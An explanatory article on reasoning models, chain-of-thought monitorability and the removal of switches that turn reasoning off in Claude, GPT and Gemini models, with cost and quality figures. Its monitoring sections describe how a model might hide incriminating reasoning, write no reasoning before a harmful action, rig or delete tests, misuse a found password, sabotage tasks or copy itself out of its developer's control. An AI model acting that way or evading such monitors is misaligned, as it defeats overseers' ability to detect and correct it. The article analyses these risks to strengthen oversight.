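# Always-on reasoning in language models, and how far that reasoning can be monitored

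## Reasoning models and the case for reading their reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. It is ordinary text, with equations, plans, false starts and corrections, so people and other programs can read it. Since 2024 AI developers have argued for reading it, because a model that is about to cheat on a task or deceive its user may first write that it intends to. How reliable this is depends on how the text is produced and what the model uses it for.

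### How a model uses its own text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the sequence so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's earlier output is therefore input for everything that follows, just like the user's question.

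Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a small example. The request asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the output comes in two parts:

| Part of the output | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147; 462 = 3 × 147 + 21; 147 = 7 × 21 + 0; so the divisor is 21 |
| Answer | The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. |

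The reasoning is Euclid's algorithm. The first division leaves a remainder of 147, which the second division needs, and the second leaves 21, which the third needs. Once 147 is on the page, the model can read it back and do one more division. Without the page it would have to get through all three before its first token of output. (What Anthropic returns as reasoning is a summary by a second model, so the raw text may look different. And a capable model could probably do a sum this small without writing anything.)

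Writing out reasoning lifts a limit of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models. Within a single step, information moves only upward through a fixed stack of layers, so the number of layers caps how many operations can depend on one another. Writing a token gets around this cap because it feeds a result from the top of the stack back in at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can solve only a narrow class of problems, roughly those that a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in parallel. With T written steps, and under a mild condition on its width, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can.

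They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but mathematicians conjecture that the other three (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit) have to be done step by step. On those three, models without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed, while models with one succeeded with few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems.

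These results concern what a transformer can compute at all, not what a trained model does on a given task. They also do not require the written tokens to mean what an English reader takes them to mean.

### How long chains of thought became standard

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that Nye and colleagues had language models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for problems about programs, before the term "chain of thought" was in use. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt would get a large model to answer step by step, and others found that simply telling the model to think step by step also worked. Early reasoning models were trained to do this without such prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, wrote a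 chain of thought before every answer. Developers then made reasoning optional. On Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, it is off until the customer turns it on. In 2026 the option to turn reasoning off began to disappear. Claude Opus 5.5 and several related models return an error when a customer tries to turn it off, although the model may still skip reasoning on an easy request. Customers can still adjust effort, a setting that asks for more or less work, including reasoning, without fixing an amount.

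The Google experiments tested whether the written reasoning itself improves answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question. This more than doubled the largest models' score on a benchmark of school maths problems, but it helped very little or did harm on problems that need a single step. In two control experiments, the model either wrote a row of dots before answering, as many as the needed equation had characters, or wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps in words before the answer, and was not explained by extra computing time or by recalling relevant knowledge.

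Li and colleagues, however, point to later experiments in which examples in the prompt helped even when their reasoning was wrong, and conclude that the form of a chain of thought may matter as much as its content. But the mistakes were in the examples, and the steps the model then wrote itself may have been sound. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led one model to a correct answer, all but two were correct in logic and arithmetic. They called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer.

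Reinforcement learning changed the purpose of the reasoning text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how a first version, R1-Zero, was trained. The model made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding and logic. A program rewarded attempts that matched the known answer or whose code passed test cases. It gave a second reward, of equal weight, for putting a marked-off passage of reasoning before the answer. Training then scored each attempt relative to the others for the same question, by subtracting the group's mean reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It made the better attempts more probable, including their reasoning tokens.

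Nobody graded the reasoning itself, but during training the average response grew steadily longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model began checking its steps and trying alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose abruptly. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy also rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

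This history has an advantage for anyone who wants to read the reasoning. When a user prompts an ordinary chat model to think step by step, the steps are part of its output, so its training to appear helpful and harmless applies to them too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning on outcomes, which does not penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning and favours whatever text helps it reach a rewarded answer. That text includes the plan for a trick if the trick earns the reward.

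The drawback of such training is that it does not reward readable reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. In a later stage, a safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. So even R1, one of the first reasoning models with a published training method, had a chain of thought that its developer had directly shaped.

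### Monitors, monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI made an early case for reading the reasoning when it announced o1. "Assuming it is faithful and legible", it wrote, the chain of thought would let the company "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that the model was manipulating the user. OpenAI therefore concluded that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, since that would make the reasoning less reliable as evidence, and that it would show users a summary instead of the raw text.

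A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads a model's actions, its reasoning or both, and flags misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor. In the paper's example, a model reports its reasoning truthfully, but in French, to a monitor that knows no French. The monitor cannot use the reasoning, even though it may contain all the information.

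They score monitorability as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 0. Plain accuracy would mislead because models misbehave at different rates, and accuracy changes with that rate even if the monitor is no better at telling misbehavior from acceptable behavior.

Faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reports the factors that caused the answer, is a more demanding standard than monitorability. Guan and colleagues argue that overseers can do without it for most practical purposes. If a model rigs the tests on a coding task, its chain of thought might leave out most of how it arrived at the code but still give the monitor what it needs by including the plan to rig the tests. The two notions overlap, however, because a monitor used to find out why a model acted is checking something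 close to faithfulness, though only for a single factor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies two aspects of monitorability that are easy to measure: legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needs.

### The argument

The fullest statement of the case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, writing in their own names. It calls the readable chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety and gives two reasons to expect it to be informative. The first is necessity, meaning that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use the text as working memory, for the architectural reason above. The second is propensity,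 a tendency to write reasoning down even when the model could manage without it. Necessity is the stronger reason, because a model cannot simply stop writing out reasoning that it needs to do the task.

The paper does not number its premises. Set out one at a time, they are these:

1. The model reasons in text when it matters.
2. The overseer can read that text.
3. The text contains what drives the behaviour.
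4. The model does not shape the text to hide it.
5. Further training leaves this so.

Therefore, reading the reasoning gives useful warning.

The theory of transformers supports the first premise, but only for behaviour that requires a lot of serial reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest risks, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, are of this kind because they require planning and avoiding detection. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general require that much reasoning. The second premise depends on models using words roughly as people do, which they learn from human writing but could in principle stop doing.

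The authors concede that the third premise does not follow from the first two. Even on a hard task, where some reasoning must pass through the text, that part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal activations.

On the fourth, they warn that a model that knows someone is reading its reasoning might learn to obscure it. By November 2025, Korbak was more definite about current models. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), he gave two reasons for optimism, one of which was that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when told to.

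The fifth premise is that monitorability is fragile. Korbak and colleagues list several ways it could be lost. Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the text drift away from legible English. Developers could reward chains of thought for being short or inoffensive. Training pressure on the final answers could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Finally, a new architecture could let models reason at length in their internal states without writing anything.

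The authors concluded that monitoring is useful but will miss some misbehaviour, and they recommended it only as an addition to other safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, likewise describes monitoring as one layer among several and "not a silver bullet", and says it will fail to catch harms that need no complex reasoning.

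This modest claim can hold even if some of its premises fail. If a model writes that it intends to sabotage a task, the overseer has a reason to look closer, even if the text leaves out much else. A chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehaviour is much weaker evidence. It supports a conclusion of good behaviour only to the extent that the model had to write out its reasoning to do the task, included the relevant part and did not tidy it up. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring chains of thought may create a false sense of safety when a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

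## What it means that reasoning cannot be switched off

The argument for reading a model's reasoning assumes that the model reasons in text when it matters. A reasoning mode that the customer cannot turn off does not guarantee this, though some companies describe it as a guarantee. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), has a "reasoning only" category for models that always produce reasoning tokens and have no off switch. These are separate properties. The leading commercial models have no off switch, but they do not always produce reasoning tokens.

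Someone who calls a model's reasoning "always on" may mean any of four things:

- The developer's software rejects a request to turn reasoning off.
- The model reasons on every request.
- The reasoning is long.
- The customer can see the reasoning.

By definition, "reasoning cannot be switched off" means only that the developer's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to the model, rejects requests to switch it off. Anyone with an account can check this by sending such a request. What else it means depends on the model, the task and the other settings.

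### Which models reject the off setting

Each request to Anthropic's API can include a "thinking" field, and Anthropic publishes a table of how 19 Claude models respond to each value of it. As of November 2026, eight of the models reject the value "disabled" and offer nothing in its place. They are Opus 5.5, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos Preview. (Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it.)

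Three other models are harder to classify. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept the off setting at high effort or below and reject it at the two levels above, so their reasoning is always on only at those two levels. Sonnet 5.5 rejects "disabled" at every level, but at high effort or below it accepts a setting called "between_tools", which removes the reasoning before the first action. With this setting, if the request involves no tools (functions outside the model that it can call, such as a web search or a file editor), Sonnet 5.5 returns only its answer, as the older Sonnet 5 does with reasoning off. If there are tools, it still returns progress updates between calls, but Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching, not as reasoning. Sonnet 5.5 therefore does not belong with the eight, even though the API always rejects "disabled", because a customer can run it much like a model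 with reasoning switched off.

OpenAI's equivalent setting is a reasoning effort of "none". OpenAI returns an error for that value on GPT-6 Astra, and also rejects it on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support it but GPT-6.1 Sol does not, so the Sol line lost the option between versions 6 and 6.1.

OpenAI's earlier models also had no setting to turn reasoning off. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, states that no model before GPT-5.1 supported the off setting, "none", and that GPT-5 Pro ran only at high effort. GPT-5.1 used "none" by default, but it was the default only briefly. The GPT-5.6 family still accepted it, and it then disappeared from the top models.

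The evidence for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is less direct. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists three reasoning levels for the model (low, medium and high), with medium as the default and no off setting. Google's *OpenAI compatibility*, which covers requests written in OpenAI's format, says that Argon treats a request for "minimal" reasoning as "low". The same guide says that customers cannot turn reasoning off, but it names only Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gemini 3 models. Google Cloud says the same about Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Argon very probably works the same way, but this is an inference from the lack of an off setting.

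| Model | Can the customer switch reasoning off? | Lowest setting | Who decides how much? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Low effort | The model, guided by effort |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only before the first action, at high effort or below | "between_tools" | The model, guided by effort |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | At high effort or below | Off | The model, guided by effort |
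| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, and off is the default | Off | The customer sets a token budget |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Low effort | The model, guided by effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Off | The model, guided by effort |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google lists no off value | Low | The model, guided by the level |
| MiniMax M3, hosted by Together AI | Yes, but on is the default | Off | The customer chooses the mode |

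Anthropic and OpenAI have kept an off setting for reasoning on some of their smaller, faster models and removed it from their most capable ones. OpenAI recommends its off setting, "none", for uses such as voice and classification, where an extra second of delay matters more than depth. Google lists no off setting even for its fast model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

With open-weight models, a customer's control over reasoning depends largely on the host. Together AI lets customers turn reasoning on or off in MiniMax M3. *Reasoning effort*, documentation from another hosting company, Doubleword, describes a non-thinking mode for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The host also partly determines what happens when a customer requests an effort level that the model cannot represent. Doubleword returns an error, whereas Google's compatibility layer silently substitutes the nearest level.

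In Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, the switch for reasoning is part of the prompt. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user letanloc complained that the model spent over a minute on a simple question and asked how to stop it reasoning. A reply explained that a marker at the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) normally turns reasoning on, and that removing the marker turns it off. Another user doubted that this worked. A documented off switch may therefore not stop a model from reasoning, and a model may also skip reasoning even when it has no such switch.

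Anyone who runs the weights can also write the beginning of the model's output. They could insert an empty reasoning passage, already closed, and let the model continue with its answer. Anthropic's API prevents customers from doing this with Claude 4.6 and later versions by rejecting requests that supply the start of the reply. Without such a restriction, "reasoning only" describes a model's default behavior and doesn't limit what the person running it can do.

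### Who decides how much the model reasons

Under Anthropic's older method, the customer set the amount of reasoning by giving the model a token budget. Claude Opus 4.7 and every later model except Mythos Preview reject such a budget. They use adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes this decision as a judgement about how complex the request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer.

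The customer influences this judgement by setting an effort level, of which recent Claude models have up to five. At low effort the model keeps reasoning to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks. At medium it may still skip reasoning for simple queries. At high it reasons on most requests that would benefit, and at "xhigh" and "max" it reasons more readily and at greater length. At max, only the overall cap on output limits that length. The default is high on most models but medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a customer who moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting a level will go from medium to high effort.

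Effort is a soft control because Anthropic writes the effort level and the thinking configuration into the prompt, where the model reads them along with the customer's question. The model has presumably learned in training to reason more or less in response, but this doesn't force it to produce a reasoning passage, just as an instruction to be thorough doesn't guarantee a thorough answer.

The software enforces the cap on output tokens by counting them and stopping the model at the limit, whatever the model is doing. Google notes that its cap does not change how the model divides its effort. A customer can use a cap to cut reasoning short but cannot set a minimum.

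OpenAI's reasoning models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at any given effort level, and Gemini models by default adjust how much they reason to the complexity of the request. OpenAI says its models may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. When Gemini 4 Argon runs in the background, Google lets it exceed the usual limit of 65,536 output tokens and produce up to about a million tokens of reasoning and answer combined, minus the length of the input. The fact that a model's reasoning is always on therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is long.

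The fact that a model always reasons does not show that anyone outside the company can read its reasoning. The eight Claude models return an empty reasoning field unless the customer asks for a summary, and OpenAI's API does not return the raw reasoning at all. The hosting company Vercel warns its customers that turning reasoning on does not guarantee visible reasoning text, and that leaving the text out of the response does not turn off the reasoning.

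### When an always-on model writes no reasoning

Even a Claude model whose reasoning cannot be switched off may skip reasoning on an easy question. The response then contains no thinking block, the part that holds reasoning. Anthropic tells developers not to write software that assumes every turn begins with a thinking block, and says that no effort level guarantees one on every request.

An example in an earlier edition of OpenAI's guide, *Reasoning models*, points the other way. The sample request is for the capital of France, at low effort. The response includes a summary of the reasoning, to the effect that the question is easy and the answer should be brief, perhaps with a hint of the city's charm. One sample cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that some reasoning models write out reasoning even for a question that hardly needs it, and that this reasoning may contain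 little of interest to an overseer.

It is harder to tell from outside how much a Gemini model has reasoned. Google says the model's responses always include an encrypted record of its reasoning state, even after minimal reasoning. The readable summary may be missing if the model did not reason enough to produce one. A customer who receives the record without a summary therefore cannot tell from the text whether the model reasoned briefly or hardly at all.

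Skipping reasoning on an easy question is mostly harmless, but it matters more when a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools. The model issues a tool call, the customer's software runs it and returns the result in a new request, and the model selects its next step. One task may take dozens of these requests, and the model can reason or skip reasoning on each.

A model whose reasoning cannot be switched off can still act without reasoning immediately beforehand. In Anthropic's basic example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, calls a weather tool, receives the temperature and answers without reasoning again. Anthropic says the first request after new user input typically contains most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process tool results can skip it, even at the xhigh and max effort levels. The model also tends to reason less per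 request as a conversation grows longer.

On some of the eight models, a customer can deliberately get a response with no thinking block by sending an API request that forces the model to call a tool. If a model in adaptive mode accepts the request, its response begins with the tool call. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview accept such requests, although none of them allows reasoning to be turned off. Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, their 5.2 successors and Opus 5.5 return an error. Reasoning is therefore always on in a stricter sense in the newer models, because they block one way of avoiding it.

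Customers can also try to reduce reasoning with an ordinary instruction. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message when a customer wants less reasoning on that turn, for example on routine confirmations during a longer task. The effect varies even between models with identical entries in the table of settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.1 usually follows such an instruction, but that in the company's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. The guide gives no rates, and its claim about Fable 5.2 does not cover low effort.

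Haiku 5.5 has an off setting at most effort levels, but the same phrase does not reliably reduce its reasoning. The phrase usually works on Fable 5.1, which has no off setting. An overseer therefore can't tell from whether the API rejects "disabled" how easily a prompt can stop the model from reasoning, and has to test the model on the kind of work it will do.

Testers who count thinking blocks could conclude that an agent reasoned before actions it took without reasoning, because several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, also put progress updates in these blocks. With the default display, both reasoning blocks and progress updates arrive empty. If the customer asks for summaries, both contain text, and Anthropic says that the two cannot be distinguished. The number of reasoning tokens, which Anthropic reports with each response, is probably a better guide to how much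 the model wrote, although it does not show what the text was about.

### What the first premise gets from "always on"

Making reasoning impossible to switch off removes one cause of missing reasoning. A customer who wants faster answers cannot disable reasoning in Opus 5.5, and neither can an attacker who has taken over the customer's account. This closes a large and predictable gap in monitoring for a developer that monitors reasoning across all its traffic.

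The remaining gaps depend mainly on the model's own judgement, which Anthropic describes as being about whether reasoning would improve the answer. This is a problem for monitoring because an overseer cares whether the next action could do harm. The two often go together, since elaborate misconduct takes planning, but a harmful action can be very easy. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files and a search result happens to contain an administrator's password. Using the password takes one short command. A model could issue it without having written anything since the search, at any effort level, even if nobody can switch off its reasoning.

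However, an action does not need its own reasoning if an earlier passage already explains it. An agent that decides in its reasoning at the start of a task to delete a set of failing tests may delete them ten steps later without comment, and a monitor that reads the whole record will find the plan. Recent Claude models also keep reasoning from earlier turns in context by default, so an old plan can keep guiding the model's actions. When a model skips reasoning at a later step, it may therefore only be carrying out a plan it has already written down.

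That reply covers actions the model planned in advance. It does not cover the password, which the agent had not yet seen when it wrote its plan. Tool results continually bring in new information like this, and Anthropic says reasoning may be absent on the requests that process them.

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on hard tasks, not on an API setting. An adaptive model is also most likely to write at length on hard tasks. For these tasks, their first premise is about as strong when reasoning can be switched off as when it cannot, provided that the customer has left it on. For easy but consequential actions, an always-on model can reason in text but might not, so the overseer has to check the record of each action for reasoning text.

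## What users gain and lose without an off switch

A customer with hard tasks would leave reasoning on anyway, and the model may skip it on easy requests. The missing off switch therefore matters most when the model reasons but the customer would have preferred a quick, cheap answer. That customer pays more, waits longer and sometimes gets no answer. In return, customers are protected from a mode that does not always work properly. For example, turning reasoning off on Claude Opus 5 can make a tool call fail without an error message.

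### Cost, delay and cut-off answers

Anthropic charges the output price for reasoning, even when the customer never sees it. A sample usage record in its documentation lists 348 output tokens, 312 of them reasoning, which leaves about 36 for the answer. Anthropic does not say which model the sample comes from. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, it would cost about 1.39 cents:

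| Part of the output | Tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 312 | 1.25 cents |
| Answer | 36 | 0.14 cents |
| Total | 348 | 1.39 cents |

Reasoning makes up 90% of the cost of this request. A million such requests would cost the customer $13,920 with reasoning and $1,440 without it. The price is the same whether the reasoning is hidden or summarized. The customer also can't check the token count, because Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning text.

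Customers can pay for the same reasoning more than once. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in context, and Anthropic bills it as input on each later request. On Fable 5.2, the input price is a fifth of the output price, so after five more requests the customer has paid as much for the reasoning as input as it cost to generate. Prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning of a conversation for reuse, makes this input much cheaper, at $0.20 per million tokens.

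With no off switch, lowering effort is the customer's main way to save money, but changing it partway through a conversation can be expensive. The effort level is part of the prompt, so changing it usually makes the cached prompt unusable. In Anthropic's demonstration on Opus 5.5, lowering effort from medium to low means the API has to process and store all 3,546 cached tokens again. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an article on Anthropic's Claude site, puts the price of storing tokens at 1.25 times the normal input price. For Opus 5.5, that is $5 per million tokens, 25 times the price of reading them from the cache. Some models avoid this by accepting a change of effort inside a message.

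Reasoning also delays the answer, because the reasoning comes first. If every token in the sample record took equally long to generate, the answer would begin after 90% of the generation time had passed. Hiding the reasoning shortens the wait somewhat, because the server doesn't have to send that text, but the model still has to generate all of it before answering. Customers who want faster answers can pay double the price per token for Fable 5.2's fast mode. Anthropic warns that higher effort in the Claude apps means longer waits and makes users reach their usage limits faster.

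A cap on output covers both the reasoning and the answer, so the model can reach it before it starts the answer. With a cap of 300 tokens, the sample request would have stopped in the middle of its reasoning. The customer would have paid 1.2 cents and received no answer, even though the answer alone would have fit in an eighth of the cap.

Customers who move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 are likely to run into this problem. Some kept a small token cap workable by telling Fable 5.1 to answer directly. At its default effort, Fable 5.2 reasons despite that instruction, so on the same request it can run out of tokens before it produces any text. Anthropic advises these customers to raise the cap or lower the effort. A higher cap gives less protection against a large bill, though that protection was always limited for an agent because the cap applies to each request, not to the whole task.

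### The conflict with forced tool calls

Customers force tool calls to guarantee an action or to get data in a fixed format that other software can read. But the model cannot reason before a forced call.

Suppose a travel site forces its model to call a booking function that has a field for the total price after discounts. The model must either add up the fares inside the call, perhaps in a field meant for comments, or guess the total. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, forced calls are rejected because the model would write its working into the tool's arguments and make them worse, though Anthropic does not say by how much.

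Reasoning conflicted with forced tool calls even before it was always on. On earlier Claude models, the API rejected forced calls when customers set a token budget for reasoning, but customers could turn reasoning off and then force the call. On Fable 5.1 and 5.2, they can't turn reasoning off, so they can't force a call.

Anthropic suggests that customers name the tool in the prompt and turn on a strict mode that makes the arguments match the required format. Strict mode does not guarantee that the model will call the tool, so a program that used to receive a call every time now also has to handle plain-text replies. The customer depends on the model following the instruction in the prompt, which Anthropic says Fable 5.1 does "reliably", without giving a rate. Customers who manage their own encryption keys cannot use strict mode on Fable 5.2, so they have to check the arguments in their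 own code.

Customers see only a summary of a model's reasoning, but they receive a tool call's arguments in full because their software needs them to run the tool. If a model is forced to call a tool and does its reasoning in the arguments, customers can read all of that reasoning, though it may be poor.

### What goes wrong with reasoning off

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes two faults that occasionally appear when customers turn reasoning off. In one, the model writes a tool call into its reply as ordinary text. The tool never runs, but the turn ends normally, so the customer's software receives no error. The stray text also stays in the conversation and affects later turns. This fault is most common in tool-heavy work such as search.

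The other fault is that the model puts internal markup into its visible reply, including the tags that normally enclose reasoning. Telling the model not to reason makes this more frequent, which suggests that it still tends to reason in writing when it has no separate place to do so, much as it reasons in the arguments of a forced tool call when it can write nothing else. Anthropic offers a prompt that reduces both faults but recommends leaving reasoning on at a lower effort instead.

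With reasoning off, Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the customer has asked for output in JSON, a common data format.

Anthropic publishes no rates for these faults, so a customer cannot tell how often they occur. They matter most to people who run agents, because an agent that continues as if it had run a search when it has not will base later steps on a result that does not exist. Someone who sorts support emails without tools can easily filter out a stray tag and has no tool calls to lose.

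A model can also fail to make tool calls when reasoning is on. Martin tested Opus 5.5 as a customer support agent with a prompt that told it to think in a scratchpad, an instruction left over from older models. On three tickets, the model wrote the tool call inside its reasoning and never carried it out.

### How much reasoning improves results

Anthropic says that Opus 5 does better on most tasks with reasoning on at low effort than with reasoning off at a similar cost. It gives no figures for this comparison, which is the one that customers who miss the off switch would most want to see. Outsiders can run the comparison themselves on Opus 5, which has an off setting, but not on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. On those two models, researchers have also lost the baseline they would use to measure how much reasoning contributes.

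In an older, related experiment, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three configurations on the retail part of Tau-Bench, which tests customer service agents that use tools. The best configuration included a "think" tool, which only gave the model a place to write down thoughts during the task. It scored 0.812 for success on a single attempt, without any added instructions on how to use the tool. The result supports giving an agent somewhere to reason, but it comes from a much weaker model than those that now lack an off switch.

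In more recent figures, Martin reports that Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max effort on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of 50 very hard programming tasks. The cost per task rose from $5.35 to $19.00. Low effort cost less per task solved, roughly $47 compared with $61, but it solved little more than a third as many tasks. The extra effort is worth paying for if a customer needs these particular problems solved.

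However, some of Fable 5's gain may have come from running its code more often or reading more files, rather than from reasoning. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Effort* explains that the effort setting affects every token in the response, including tool calls, and that a model makes fewer tool calls at low effort.

Fable 5.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, are better evidence about reasoning because the model had no tools. Raising effort from low to max increased its score from about 53% to about 61% and its cost per question from $0.30 to $2.23, more than seven times as much. The final step to max raised the cost by 46% and the score by about half a percentage point, which Martin puts within the normal variation between runs.

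On some tasks, extra reasoning barely improves accuracy. In another of Martin's tests, an automated tool looked for ways to run Opus 5.5 more cheaply on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. It set effort to low, cached part of the prompt and sent the requests in discounted batches. Reasoning tokens fell by about 84%, yet accuracy changed by less than a point. Caching and batching should lower the cost without affecting the answers, so the stable accuracy is fair evidence that most of the removed reasoning was unnecessary. The three changes together cut the cost by 67%.

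A customer can also mistake a missing instruction for a lack of reasoning. In a customer support test, Sonnet 5 at low effort got 88.9% of the training tickets right, ten points below Opus 5 at the same effort. The automated tool read the failures and added rules to the prompt about where to send tickets and how large a refund could be. Sonnet 5 then matched Opus 5's 98.9% on the same tickets at no extra cost. On 14 tickets held back from the search, the new set-up scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original, which ran Opus 4.8 at high effort. Fourteen tickets are too few to measure the difference precisely.

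The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is weaker. Martin says that high effort can lead a model to overthink and give worse answers, since deliberation helps only "while there's still evidence to find". Anthropic similarly said that max effort on Opus 4.7 added a lot of cost for small gains on most work, and could cause overthinking on some tasks with a fixed output format. Neither reports a score that fell as effort rose. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered accuracy on some single-step problems, but their models were prompted to reason rather than trained to.

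Martin's scratchpad test is the closest recent case. In it, an instruction to write more reasoning led to lost tool calls. The prompt with that instruction was one of six outdated prompts in the test. Cleaning up all six raised accuracy by about two points on average, but one of them contained a retired setting that made the API reject requests, so the average doesn't show how much harm the extra reasoning did.

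Martin says that a model at low effort may reason too little and answer from the first search result when it needed the third, and that the answer will still look finished. Anthropic warns of a similar risk with Sonnet 5 on moderately complex tasks. Customers can't easily notice this without testing the same tasks at a higher effort level.

All the recent figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tokens that reasoning uses. Some, such as the finding that max effort on Humanity's Last Exam adds cost but no measurable accuracy, are easier to believe because they run against its commercial interest. But the figures cover only a handful of tasks, and they support choosing an effort level for each task much better than they support a rule that a model should always be able to reason.

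### Why developers remove the switch

Quality is the closest thing to a reason that Anthropic's documentation gives for the lack of an off switch. Anthropic writes that a model answering in a single pass "has to get everything right on the first try", with no chance to check its work or change its approach. It also cites quality when it explains why it rejects forced tool calls and when it advises leaving reasoning on in Opus 5. *Prompting best practices* adds that adaptive thinking reliably did better in Anthropic's internal evaluations than the older method with a token budget. That result supports letting the model decide how much to reason, but it has no bearing on whether customers should be able to turn reasoning off. None of these guides gives monitoring as a reason.

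Lower quality with reasoning off does not fully explain why the off switch was removed. A company can warn customers that a mode works less well and still let them choose it, as Anthropic does with Opus 5. Customers who already left reasoning on gain nothing directly from losing the option. Any other motives for the removal can only be inferred.

The most plausible reason for removing the off setting is that a single mode is easier to build. A developer that trains a model mainly to reason before it acts has to do extra training and testing to make it behave well without reasoning, and the faults in Opus 5 look like the result of that work falling short. Haiku 5.5 may have kept its off setting because more of its customers care about speed. Removing the setting would also benefit users indirectly if the effort saved goes into improving the remaining mode.

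Money is another possible motive, since Anthropic earns more when its models write more. However, it set the default effort on Opus 5.5 to medium, a level below Opus 5's default. It also lets the models skip reasoning and publishes detailed advice on spending less. These choices don't rule out that motive, but a company that mainly wanted to sell reasoning tokens would probably have made low effort harder to use.

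Anthropic seems to have left out the off switch for the sake of quality, with the benefit for monitoring as a by-product. Monitoring may also have played a part, since a company that reads its models' reasoning benefits when users can't turn that reasoning off. But if monitoring were the main purpose, Anthropic would probably require the model to reason before consequential actions, and it does not.

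An overseer should be careful about relying on an off switch. OpenAI's short-lived default of "none" shows how quickly a company can introduce and withdraw such a setting. If a future model works well without reasoning, Anthropic's published reasons would not justify withholding the off switch from customers who want faster and cheaper answers.

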